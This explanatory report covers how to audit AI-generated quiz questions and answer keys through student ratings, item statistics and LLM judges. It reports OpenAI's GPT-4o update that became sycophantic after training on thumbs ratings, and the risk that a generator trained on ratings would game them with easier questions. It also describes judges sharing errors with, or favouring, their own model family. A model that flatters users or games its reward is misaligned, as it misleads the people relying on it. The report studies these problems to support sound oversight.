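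Repeated complaints can also expose a flaw in how a platform generates questions. Computing was the only subject in the VitalSource study with more thumbs down than thumbs up, so Johnson and colleagues read all 71 computing questions that had received at least two thumbs down. They found two frequent problems. Some questions came from worked examples and tested nothing worth remembering, such as one based on the statement that "the sample program below" uses constants. In others, the missing word was too general for the subject. The developers could correct both by changing the generation rules, which would improve thousands of unrated questions.

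A written comment is more useful than a thumbs up or down because it can name the fault. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a circuit-analysis tutor that ran on GPT-4o, reports 66 replies to a question about whether the homework feedback was useful. About 91% said it was, and one reported an error. Another student wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct, a fault specific enough for a teacher to check in a minute. The researchers filed this comment under "Other", so a count of reported errors would have missed it. If student 58 had typed "I think 24 metres is right" beside the thumbs down on the trolley question, the teacher would have known to check the key.

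Platforms can make ratings more useful to an audit by asking a narrower question. Answers to "Was this helpful?" mix together difficulty, relevance and mood. A separate button for "I think this is wrong", with a box for the reason, would at least separate reports of errors from other complaints. The studies from Göttingen and by Steinbach and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to students who know the topic, which a platform can judge from their earlier answers. It should leave out their answers to the item being rated, since a wrong answer key would lower the scores of students who were right.

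### Ratings as a training target

Besides reading the ratings, a developer can train a model to earn better ones, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows the risk. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes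 the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and the results, including thumbs ratings, suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Managers went with the users, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases over expert concerns even when user tests look good.

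If a platform trained a question-writing model on thumbs ratings, the model could improve its ratings by writing easier questions, without making the answer keys more accurate. At VitalSource, students who got a question right the first time gave about 60% fewer thumbs down than those who got it wrong. Johnson and colleagues propose the more limited step of leaving out questions built on less important sentences and words, which they estimate would cut thumbs down from 2.00 to about 1.62 per 1,000 sessions. A teacher can judge whether those are good questions to drop. When a model is trained directly on the ratings, nobody chooses which features of the questions will change, and a falling rate of thumbs down is no longer evidence that the content has fewer errors.

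## What students' answers reveal about faulty items

Few students rate questions, but every answer is evidence about the question, and answers can expose a fault that no student has noticed. If the best students in a course answer 24 metres to the trolley question and the platform marks them wrong, an auditor has good reason to check the answer key.

### Measuring a question by its answers

The simplest statistic is the share correct, the proportion of students whose answer matches the key. A wrong key lowers it, but so does anything else that makes a question hard. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025), 25 students in an operating-systems course got either the instructor's own question or a ChatGPT one at random. They averaged 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's, even though the instructor had worked through every ChatGPT question before using it.

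Item discrimination shows how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. One measure is the correlation between success on the question (1 or 0) and the total score:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*M*₁ is the average total score of the students marked right, *M*₀ is the average for those marked wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores, and *p* is the share of students marked right. Test designers usually want a correlation of at least 0.2. The total should leave out the question itself, especially in a short quiz, because including it inflates the correlation. In a quiz of ten equally variable but unrelated questions, each would have a correlation of 0.32 with a total that included it.

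Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025), in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, use a simpler index. They take the percentage of the top 27% of students who answered a question correctly and subtract the percentage of the bottom 27% who did. They note that a negative result can mean the answer key is wrong.

Total scores are hard to compare when students answer different questions, as they do on most practice platforms. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability for each student and two properties for each question, using all the answers at once. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

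*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. For a question with *b* = −0.45 and *a* = 1.3, a student of average ability (*θ* = 0) has a 64% chance of answering correctly, compared with 87% for a student at *θ* = 1 and 33% for one at *θ* = −1. If *a* were negative, stronger students would be less likely to answer correctly than weaker ones.

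### A wrong key, a hard question and two right answers

Suppose the trolley question has four options: 7 metres (A), 24 metres (B), 12 metres (C) and 48 metres (D). B is correct, but the answer key lists C. Sixty students answer. On the rest of the test, the strongest 20 scored 16 out of 20, the middle 20 scored 12 and the weakest 20 scored 8. The first row of the table shows their choices, and the other rows show two more invented questions that also have C as the key.

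| | Strongest 20 (B / C) | Middle 20 (B / C) | Weakest 20 (B / C) | Marked right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key: only B is right | 17 / 2 | 11 / 5 | 5 / 7 | 23% | −0.24 |
| Hard question: only C is right | 4 / 9 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 23% | +0.34 |
| Two right answers: B and C | 10 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 4 / 6 | 37% | +0.13 |

On the trolley question, the 14 students marked right averaged 10.57 on the rest of the test, and the other 46 averaged 12.43. With a standard deviation of 3.27, this gives a correlation of −0.24 between being marked right on this question and scoring well on the rest. Changing the answer key to B raises the share of students marked right to 55% and the correlation to +0.49.

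The hard question and the one with the wrong key have the same share correct, but the correlation distinguishes them because the few students who get the hard question right are mostly strong ones. When a question has two right answers, the strong students split between them, so the correlation is weak. Accepting both answers would raise it to +0.41.

An auditor should therefore look at which options the strongest students choose, as well as the correlation. Witsken and colleagues rejected a question that could have led strong students to choose different options. It asked how many disk operations a computer needs to find a file, but didn't state which information was already in memory. Different reasonable assumptions led to different answers, some of which weren't among the options.

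### Faults found in practice

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) tested this approach on nine question sets used to evaluate AI models, with 40 to 91 models per set as test takers instead of students. It looked for questions on which success correlated only weakly, or negatively, with success on the others. Reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each set and, in the best case, found real flaws in 42 of them.

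Some of the flaws were in the marking software. On one arithmetic question, it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places. No single statistic found every flawed question. Results improved when more models from more organisations took the test, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

A negative correlation is harder to interpret when it comes from students' answers. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, gave 159 Australian medical students 25 questions from Microsoft Copilot and 25 from a paediatrician. Three of Copilot's questions had negative correlations, and none of the paediatrician's did. A paediatrician had checked Copilot's answers, so the keys may have been right and the fault may have been in something else, such as the wording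 or the incorrect answer options.

*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that ChatGPT-5.1 drafted and doctors edited. In answers from 73 doctors in Singapore, 6 of the 30 edited questions had negative correlations, compared with 3 of the 30 written by educators. The average correlation was also lower for the edited questions (0.09 against 0.18). These doctors' ratings of difficulty, clarity and relevance didn't differ between the two sets, so the difference showed only in their answers.

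However, the six negative correlations aren't good evidence that those six questions are bad. If every edited question had a true correlation of 0.09, chance alone would make about seven of the 30 correlations negative in a group of 73 students.

### How many answers it takes

In *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual assessment* (2014), a study of a university electrostatics test, correlations below 0.24 were not statistically significant with 45 students. In *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics (CUE)* (2015), the threshold for significance was 0.09 with 421 students.

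The number of answers matters even more when an auditor screens a whole bank. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and a true correlation of −0.24, while the other 950 have a true correlation of 0.2. The auditor flags every item whose measured correlation is negative. With 20 answers per item, this catches about 42 of the wrong keys but also flags roughly 190 sound items, so only about 18% of the flagged items have wrong keys. With 200 answers per item, it catches virtually all the wrong keys and flags only about two sound items.

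### Faults that the correlation misses

The wrong trolley key had a negative correlation because the strong students knew the right answer. The correlation gives no warning if those students share the mistake in the key. Suppose the platform's explanation teaches that distance is acceleration multiplied by time. The most diligent students may learn this, answer 12 metres and be marked right, while students who skipped the explanation answer 24 metres. The wrong key would then have a positive correlation, and the question would look good.

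The same could happen if students paste questions into a chatbot that makes the same mistake as the generator. Those students would also get high total scores, so they would count as strong students in the statistics. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't be sure their students worked without outside help.

A question can have an ordinary correlation and still be faulty. In *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012), one question had a correlation of 0.32 even though the students' course had not covered its topic enough. A sound question can also have a low correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest, such as applying principles in a test mostly about facts.

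The correlation is also of little use for very easy items. It can't be calculated when everyone gets an item right, which happened with about 70% of the questions in An and Wang's data-science courses. If almost everyone gets an item right, a few slips by strong students can make the correlation negative. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* reports dropping an expert-written question with a correlation of −0.20, although 86% of students answered it correctly. Its key was worded unclearly, but most students evidently understood it.

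An easy question with a wrong key is simpler to spot. Nearly everyone chooses the same "wrong" option, and the share marked correct falls close to zero. Random guessing on a four-option question gives 25%, so a share far below that means another option is drawing students away from the keyed answer. That option may be the right answer or a common misconception, and an expert has to decide which.

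### Careless answers and retries

Some answers carry no information about the question. VitalSource estimates that in about 12% of interactions with its fill-in-the-blank questions, students enter something that isn't a genuine attempt. If a third of the students in each group clicked at random on the trolley question, the correlation for the wrong key would shrink from −0.24 to −0.16, and an auditor would need more than twice as many answers to detect it with the same confidence.

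Response times can help remove these answers. Nobody can read the trolley question and work out the distance in two seconds. For each question, an auditor can find the response time below which students choose each option about equally often, as they would if they were clicking at random, and use that as the minimum. The filter must remove fast answers whether they are right or wrong, or it will distort the share of correct answers.

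A student may answer quickly but genuinely because they have seen the question before, or slowly because they left the room. Time limits also affect how students answer. Knight and colleagues allowed one minute per question, so a student who needed longer had to guess or leave it blank.

Low effort can also make sound questions look bad. Across VitalSource's textbooks, students get about 61% of fill-in-the-blank questions right on the first try. In 19 course sections where teachers assigned the questions as homework, the figure was about 83%. An auditor who compares a question from an assigned course with one from voluntary practice may mistake a difference in effort for a difference in quality.

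Retries can hide a wrong key. VitalSource lets students try as often as they like, so a student who first answers 24 metres may keep trying until the platform accepts the wrong key, 12. Counting only final answers would make the item look easy. *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013) describes calculating discrimination both from first responses alone and from all responses. First responses are better evidence of a wrong key because the student hasn't yet learned what the platform will accept.

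### A field study of AI-generated exams

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, August 2025) is the largest test of these statistics on LLM-written questions. It covers 1,686 students in 91 American college classes, mostly in science, technology and mathematics. In 71 of the classes, 1,208 students took ten-question exams that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from their own course materials. The other 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, took ten questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a college-level course taught in American high schools.

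For each course, o3-mini generated and evaluated questions until it had approved 20. It then rechecked the answers, removed any question whose key it marked as wrong, and ranked the rest by difficulty. The ten hardest became the exam. All students had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester, which let the researchers place both groups on one ability scale.

| | AI-generated | AP Statistics |
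|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (*b*) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (*a*) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Peak reliability of the exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AI-generated questions were easier than the AP questions and at least roughly as good at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones. The difference in discrimination was small, with an 85% probability that the AI-generated questions had the higher true average. The comparison is limited because the researchers didn't assign exams at random, most of the AI-generated exams were in other subjects, and an LLM chose which AP questions each class received.

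A question bank can have good average discrimination and still contain wrong answer keys. An average of 1.3 could come from a bank in which 5% of the questions have no discrimination and the rest average 1.37. Isley and colleagues report that none of the AI-generated questions had low discrimination, but their statistical model made such a result unlikely for any single question. It allowed only positive values of the discrimination parameter *a*, so a wrong key could not produce a negative one. It also pulled each question's estimate towards the average for all questions, which is sensible when data are scarce, and here there were only about 17 students per AI-exam class. If four of the 17 chose the answer that a wrong key marked as correct, the model could easily fit it as a hard question with ordinary discrimination.

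Isley and colleagues give no error rate for the keys. The second check by o3-mini would have removed some mistakes, but it could have missed any that the model repeated. Students who submitted an exam more than once kept their best score on each question, which could also hide a wrong key. This affected fewer than 2% of cases.

In a study by Ahmed and colleagues, reviewers rejected 31% of 220 questions written by GPT-4 before students answered them, some for factual errors and others because they didn't fit the course. In the exams that followed, 50 of the remaining questions performed about as well as human-written ones. Because these questions had already passed review, the result doesn't show how well GPT-4's unreviewed questions would perform.

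### VitalSource's Content Improvement Service

*The Content Improvement Service* describes a VitalSource system that monitors the generated questions in all the company's textbooks and uses answer data to remove questions while students are still using them. The system applies the two-thumbs rule to the first 100 students who answer a question. It also removes a question if the share of students who answer it correctly is probably below an acceptable minimum.

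The service starts with a beta distribution with parameters 4.58 and 1.82, which has an average of 72%. This distribution fitted the share of correct answers per question in earlier VitalSource data on 809 questions. Each right answer adds one to the first parameter, and each wrong answer adds one to the second.

One fill-in-the-blank question asked what kind of "security" employees want from employers. The expected answer was "economic", but only 4 of the first 20 students gave it. The parameters became 8.58 and 17.82, which implied a 96.8% probability that the true share of correct answers was below half. Under an illustrative rule that removes a question when this probability reaches 90%, the service could have removed this one after 17 answers. The "wrong" answers included "job" and "financial", which fit the sentence just as well.

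VitalSource chose this test because estimating discrimination would take more answers. The rule would also remove the hard but sound question in the table. VitalSource loses little by this, since it generates more questions than it needs, but an auditor can't estimate the number of wrong keys from the number of removals. The service runs without human involvement. However, *Iterative improvement of automatically generated practice with the Content Improvement Service* (Jerome, Van Campenhout and colleagues, 2023) shows that people who study the service's decisions can find patterns that help improve the generator.

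### Finding bad questions before students see them

*Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions*, a 2024 VitalSource trial by Dittel, Clark and colleagues, tested whether an LLM could predict which questions the service would reject. It used 54 fill-in-the-blank questions from a university chemistry course, each answered by about 118 students on average. All 54 had passed human review, but the service's rules would have rejected 27.

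GPT-4 answered each question with a single word, and the researchers treated a wrong answer as a prediction of rejection. GPT-4 got 11 questions wrong, and 8 of these were among the 27 rejected questions, so precision was 72.7% and recall was 29.6%. When GPT-4 also saw the textbook paragraph around the question, it got only 8 wrong, and recall fell to 22.2%.

One of GPT-4's wrong answers shows why the method can work. Asked for a word to describe a characteristic feature of waves, GPT-4 answered "property", which was as good as the expected answer, "phenomenon". But the sample was small and half its questions had been rejected, so 11 questions picked at random would include at least eight rejected ones about 9% of the time. The trial also had no expert labels, and because VitalSource's software copies its sentences from textbooks, few of the rejected questions would have contained false statements.

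A larger VitalSource study, *Improving automatically generated fill-in-the-blank answer selection* (2025), used more than 1.3 million sessions. Students were 31% less likely to give a question a thumbs down when an LLM and the company's rules agreed on which word to leave blank. This suggests that an LLM can help choose questions students like better, but the study didn't test whether the LLM finds wrong answer keys.

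### Answers and ratings compared

Answers cover far more questions than ratings do. Every question that Johnson and colleagues studied had at least one answer, but fewer than 3% had a rating. Still, in the chemistry sample, the service would have rejected six questions on ratings alone, compared with 14 on the share of correct answers alone and seven on both. Ratings can also cover hints and explanations, which students don't answer.

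Answers usually reveal a fault sooner as well. The table applies three rules to the trolley question's wrong answer key, assuming that 55% of students correctly choose 24 metres and 23% choose 12 metres, the keyed answer. For ratings, it generously assumes that 2% of students give a thumbs down.

| Evidence | Answers needed | Right answers marked wrong by then |
|---|---|---|
| Low share correct | 17 | about 9 |
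| Negative correlation | 60 | 33 |
| Two thumbs down | 100 on average | about 55 |

At the thumbs-down rate VitalSource recorded after wrong first answers, a question with a wrong key would need about 660 answers on average to get two thumbs down. By then, the platform would have marked more than 360 right answers wrong. The share of answers marked correct is the fastest signal, but a low share could mean either a wrong key or a hard question. VitalSource's questions averaged 6.4 sessions each over two years, so many would never get even 17 answers.

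## How well one model catches another's mistakes

A second model can check every item before any student sees it, so a platform doesn't have to wait for students' answers. Researchers call the checking model the judge and the model that wrote the item the generator.

### Judges that see the key and judges that don't

A judge receives an item and a rubric that lists what to check and how to rate it. It returns a verdict in a fixed format that software can read. In one of their checks for the ETH Zurich chatbot, Geisler and Kortemeyer had the judge rate whether a physics problem contains misleading extra information. The rubric defines the fault, gives two possible ratings and adds examples. A problem with conflicting values for one quantity should get a 1, and a problem that mentions that a ball is red should get a 0.

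A platform can check an answer key in two ways. For the trolley question, it can show the judge the question with the key "12 m" and ask whether the key is right. Or it can show the judge only the question, have it solve the problem, and use software to compare its answer with the key.

A judge that is shown a reference answer may disregard it or rely on it too much. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when a reference answer conflicted with what a judge had learned in training, the judge tended to follow its training. That could help an auditor whose answer key is wrong. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found judges relying too much on what they were shown. Four models used a record to check whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, they missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three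 of the four caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned. A platform that shows the judge an answer key should probably warn it that the key may be wrong, and expect more false alarms.

### Three judges and one physicist

Geisler and Kortemeyer tested their checks on the 543 problems that 34 students had generated. Kortemeyer, who had taught introductory physics for over two decades, solved every problem and made about 10,000 ratings over several days. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini) then rated the same problems.

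The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They calculated it separately for problems that passed a check and problems that failed it, then averaged the two so that a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. They called a check reliable if this average was 0.80 or above.

The table shows the results for o3-mini, the best of the three judges on these checks. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

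| Check | F1 | Accuracy | Problems that failed, according to the expert | Failures the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is correct | 0.83 | 86% | about 28% | about 75% |
| The problem can be solved | 0.61 | 91% | about 9% | about 18% |
| Exactly one option is correct | 0.57 | 76% | about 25% | about 20% |

The judge found most of the wrong solutions but missed about four fifths of the other two kinds of fault. Its 91% accuracy on solvability is no better than it would get by calling every problem solvable. One possible reason is that a model can supply a missing assumption and reach an answer even when the problem as written has none.

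Only one expert rated the problems, so some of the disagreements may be the expert's errors. The judges were also among the cheaper models OpenAI offered in spring 2025, although giving o3-mini more time to reason did not improve its verdicts on solutions. Geisler and Kortemeyer point out that newer models such as GPT-5 Thinking solve about 90% of typical introductory physics problems. They suggest having such a model calculate the answer, then comparing that answer with the stored one.

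Even then, most of the flags could be false. In a bank of 1,000 items with 50 wrong keys, a judge that solves 90% of the questions would disagree with about 95 of the 950 correct keys. Even if it also flagged all 50 wrong keys, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

The study also tested what made students choose one problem over another when the chatbot offered them two. For numerical problems, a statistical model correctly predicted 84% of choices in a small test set. It relied mainly on whether the problem stated the unit for the answer and whether it hinted at a strategy, such as using conservation of energy. For multiple-choice problems, it correctly predicted 59% of choices, little better than guessing.

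Students could not know whether the stored solution was correct, although correct solutions were more common among clear, complete problems. They also tended to choose more demanding problems, which more often had wrong solutions. A student's choice of a problem is therefore weak evidence that its stored solution is correct.

### Judging more than the answer

Other studies have found model judges equally unreliable when making broader judgments of quality. *Savaal* (Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes quiz questions from long documents. The researchers asked 76 people to rate questions about their own conference papers or doctoral dissertations. GPT-4o wrote the questions and also judged them.

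On 420 questions from dissertations, GPT-4o was stricter than the experts about some qualities and more lenient about others. The experts found the answer options poor in 29% of Savaal's questions and 39% of those from a simpler method. GPT-4o approved the options in only 9.6% of Savaal's questions and 19% of the others, so it ranked the simpler method higher, while the experts ranked Savaal higher. GPT-4o rarely rated a question unusable, but the experts rejected 21% of Savaal's questions and 33% of the others. The researchers rewrote GPT-4o's instructions several times and tried software that optimises prompts, but neither brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

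*VeriMath* (2026) shows a similar gap for generated mathematics questions. An automatic verifier accepted 94% of them, but mathematics educators passed only about 56% of the ones they reviewed. Most of the gap came from questions that were at the wrong level or unclearly presented, and the educators rarely objected to the answers. The verifier's approval was therefore better evidence that an answer was correct than that a question was usable.

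Training a judge model on expert labels can improve its agreement with experts. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) built a system that reviews a model's feedback on computer science assignments before students see it. Experts labeled 200 pieces of feedback on 16 points, including whether the advice was specific and whether it misread the student's work. Models given only instructions, or instructions with a few examples, agreed poorly with the experts about content quality. After training on 100 labeled pieces, GPT-4.1 matched 79.8% of the expert labels (kappa 0.69).

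Reasoning models did particularly well at detecting false or contradictory statements, but this result is harder to interpret. The experts had been allowed to consult labels from two such models, o3 and o3-pro, when they looked for these errors. This may have moved the experts' labels towards the models' labels and inflated the measured agreement.

### Four wrong answers in common

Even an accurate judge is of limited use if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. A small example is the set of 64 environmental science questions written by Phi-2. When Wei and colleagues took the teachers' majority answer as correct, Phi-2 had missed 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.

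If the two models' mistakes were independent, the expected number of questions that both missed would be

6 × 7 / 64 ≈ 0.66

Both models gave the same wrong answer on four questions. By chance alone, they would miss four or more of the same questions only about once in 1,300 cases, and would give matching wrong answers on those questions even less often.

Some questions may have been ambiguous, with both models choosing a defensible option that was less popular with the teachers rather than making the same error. Differences in difficulty could also explain why the models missed the same questions. If all the misses fell among 12 hard questions, independent mistakes would overlap on 3.5 of them on average. This would not by itself explain why the models gave the same wrong answers.

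Most of the teachers may also have been wrong. They taught middle-school science, while the questions came from a course that prepares older students to earn college credit. If they were wrong, the models' agreement would have exposed a bad expert label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models' answers similarly led reviewers to two wrong answers in the key of an existing statistics exam.

Wei and colleagues don't show the four questions or the teachers' votes on them, so readers can't tell which of the explanations is right. An auditor who finds such a cluster should give the questions to another subject expert, preferably without showing them the models' answers or the first experts' votes.

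### Shared errors on a larger scale

Studies with thousands of questions show that overlaps like this are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

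More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. Wrong answer keys in the question sets could explain part of this, because accurate models would then agree on a right answer that the researchers counted as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

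*k* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. *k* is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if the models always succeed and fail together. For Phi-2 and Gemini, *o* is 0.922 and *e* is 0.817, so *k* is about 0.57.

A weakness of error consistency is that it counts two models as alike even when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues proposed a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

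The researchers then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without the answer keys. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Accuracy explained part of this, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

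Newer models share errors too. In September and October 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The material included chatbot replies and essays by English learners, with human ratings for comparison.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged the 84 cases that Jev, a decision model, had rated wrongly with the most confidence. They gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas about 50% would have matched if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors. However, human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

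Shared errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts. This is a problem for a platform that sends only a judge's doubtful verdicts to a second model, because it would never recheck the confident ones. No jury that combined the judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the same problem as a number of votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

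*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

### Agreement with people

LLM judges can agree because they all recognise quality or because they all favour the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, and their agreement looks the same either way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing judges with people as well as with one another. In one part of the study, five models and three human raters scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages about health, finance and everyday life.

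The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On acceptable language and made-up content, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. An auditor who saw only the judges' scores could not detect this disagreement. On the checkable requirements, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement between two people.

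Adding judges made the average score more stable but moved it towards what the judges had in common. For checkable requirements, the average of two judges already agreed with the other human raters at least as well as one person did. For the other two qualities, the researchers estimated that no number of similar judges would reach that level, although the remaining gap was small for made-up content.

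These answers were not teaching material, and results for English physics questions could differ. But the pattern suggests that an auditor can trust agreement about a number or a fact in the source more than agreement about whether an explanation is clear.

### What a second approval is worth

When a judge model makes the same mistakes as the generator, its approval is much weaker evidence that an answer key is correct than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a generator has written 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. A judge solves each question from scratch, and the platform approves the key if the judge's answer matches it.

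The first column of numbers assumes that the judge is as accurate as Gemini was on Phi-2's questions (57 out of 64) and makes its mistakes independently. The second uses the overlap Wei and colleagues found. Gemini matched Phi-2 on 55 of the 58 questions Phi-2 got right, and on four of the six Phi-2 got wrong.

| | Independent errors | Errors shared as by Phi-2 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct keys approved (of 950) | 846 | 901 |
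| Wrong keys approved (of 50) | 1 | 33 |
| Share of approved keys that are wrong | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Share of rejected keys that are wrong | 32% | 25% |

The judge's approval would almost guarantee a correct key if the models' errors were independent, but with shared errors it only reduces the chance of a wrong key from 5% to 3.6%. The judge's overall accuracy is about the same in both columns, so an auditor who knows only that figure can't tell whether errors are shared. The second column is based on six wrong answers and assumes the teachers were right about them, so it is an illustration rather than an estimate for current models.

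Rejections are still useful for choosing which keys an expert should read first, because a quarter of the rejected keys in the second column are wrong, five times the rate in the whole bank. But 33 of the 50 wrong keys are among the approved ones.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between generators. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key to mark other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they were marked wrong where only the judge had erred. An auditor who uses a judge to estimate an error rate therefore has to correct the estimate with expert labels.

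### Making the check more independent

The most common advice is to use a judge from a different model family. This reduces the risk of inflated scores for a family's own output, but it removes only part of the overlap in errors. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of questions, sharing a developer raised the chance of matching wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other. Most of the overlap was also present between models from different developers.

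A platform can choose a judge better by testing several on items that experts have already labeled. It should compare how many of the generator's wrong answer keys each judge catches and how many correct keys it flags by mistake. The judge with the highest overall accuracy may not catch the most wrong keys.

Tools can provide a check that doesn't depend on what a model has learned. A calculator that evaluates ½ × 3 × 4² will always return 24, and running the NumPy code from the Drexel question would show that none of its four options matches the output. However, a model usually sets up the calculation. If it enters 3 × 4 for the trolley's distance, the result will match the wrong key. For common types of problem, a teacher can write and test the formula once, and the platform can apply it to every question of that type.

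For factual subjects, the platform can give the judge the textbook passage or other source behind the item. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this kind of change on seven sets of tasks, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The results depended more on what the judges saw than on which judge was used. About a tenth of the source material gave almost all of the benefit, so a well-chosen passage may be enough.

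When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to follow, the answers got worse on two kinds of task. Giving a judge a correct reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but for news summaries, adding a reference summary to the source cancelled most of the source's benefit.

*ActuBench* (2026), a system that writes questions for actuaries, uses source notes in this way. A separate verifier model receives the question, the answer key, the reasons for that answer and notes from Wikipedia. It checks for conflicts with the notes, missing assumptions and a second defensible answer. It flagged more than three in five draft questions for repair, many more than models had flagged when checking their own work. The verifier was stricter, but only expert labels could show how many of its flags were right. Checking against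 a source also can't reveal errors in the source itself.

If the judge solves the question without seeing the key, a wrong key can't influence its answer. Adding "none of the above" to the options, as Wei and colleagues did, lets the judge report that no option is right. Asking the judge to assess each option separately could also reveal a second correct one. These methods don't help if the judge has learned the same misconception as the generator.

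The statistics exam in *Beyond Accuracy* shows how this can work with several models. The researchers compared the models' answers with the keys and reviewed by hand every question on which at most one model matched the key. One of these questions had one of the two wrong keys, which said that a study supported neither type of inference when it did support an inference about the population. Other questions that nearly every model missed had sound keys but were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

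## Whether judges favour content from their own model family

An LLM judge can score an item too high because the same model, or a related one, wrote it, even if the judge can answer the question correctly. Researchers call this self-preference. Suppose GPT and Claude each write a correct, equally clear explanation of why the accelerating trolley in the physics question travels 24 metres. If a GPT judge gives GPT's explanation 4.5 out of 5 and Claude's 4, the scores are unfair even though the judge has made no mistake in physics.

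Self-preference and shared errors are separate problems with different remedies. A judge that solves each question without seeing the answer key gives no score that could favour its own model family, but it can still repeat the generator's mistake.

### Three possible causes

The first explanation is that a model recognises its own writing. Żatuchin (2026) reviews the early research in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked three models' preference for their own news summaries to an ability to recognise those summaries. Two later studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

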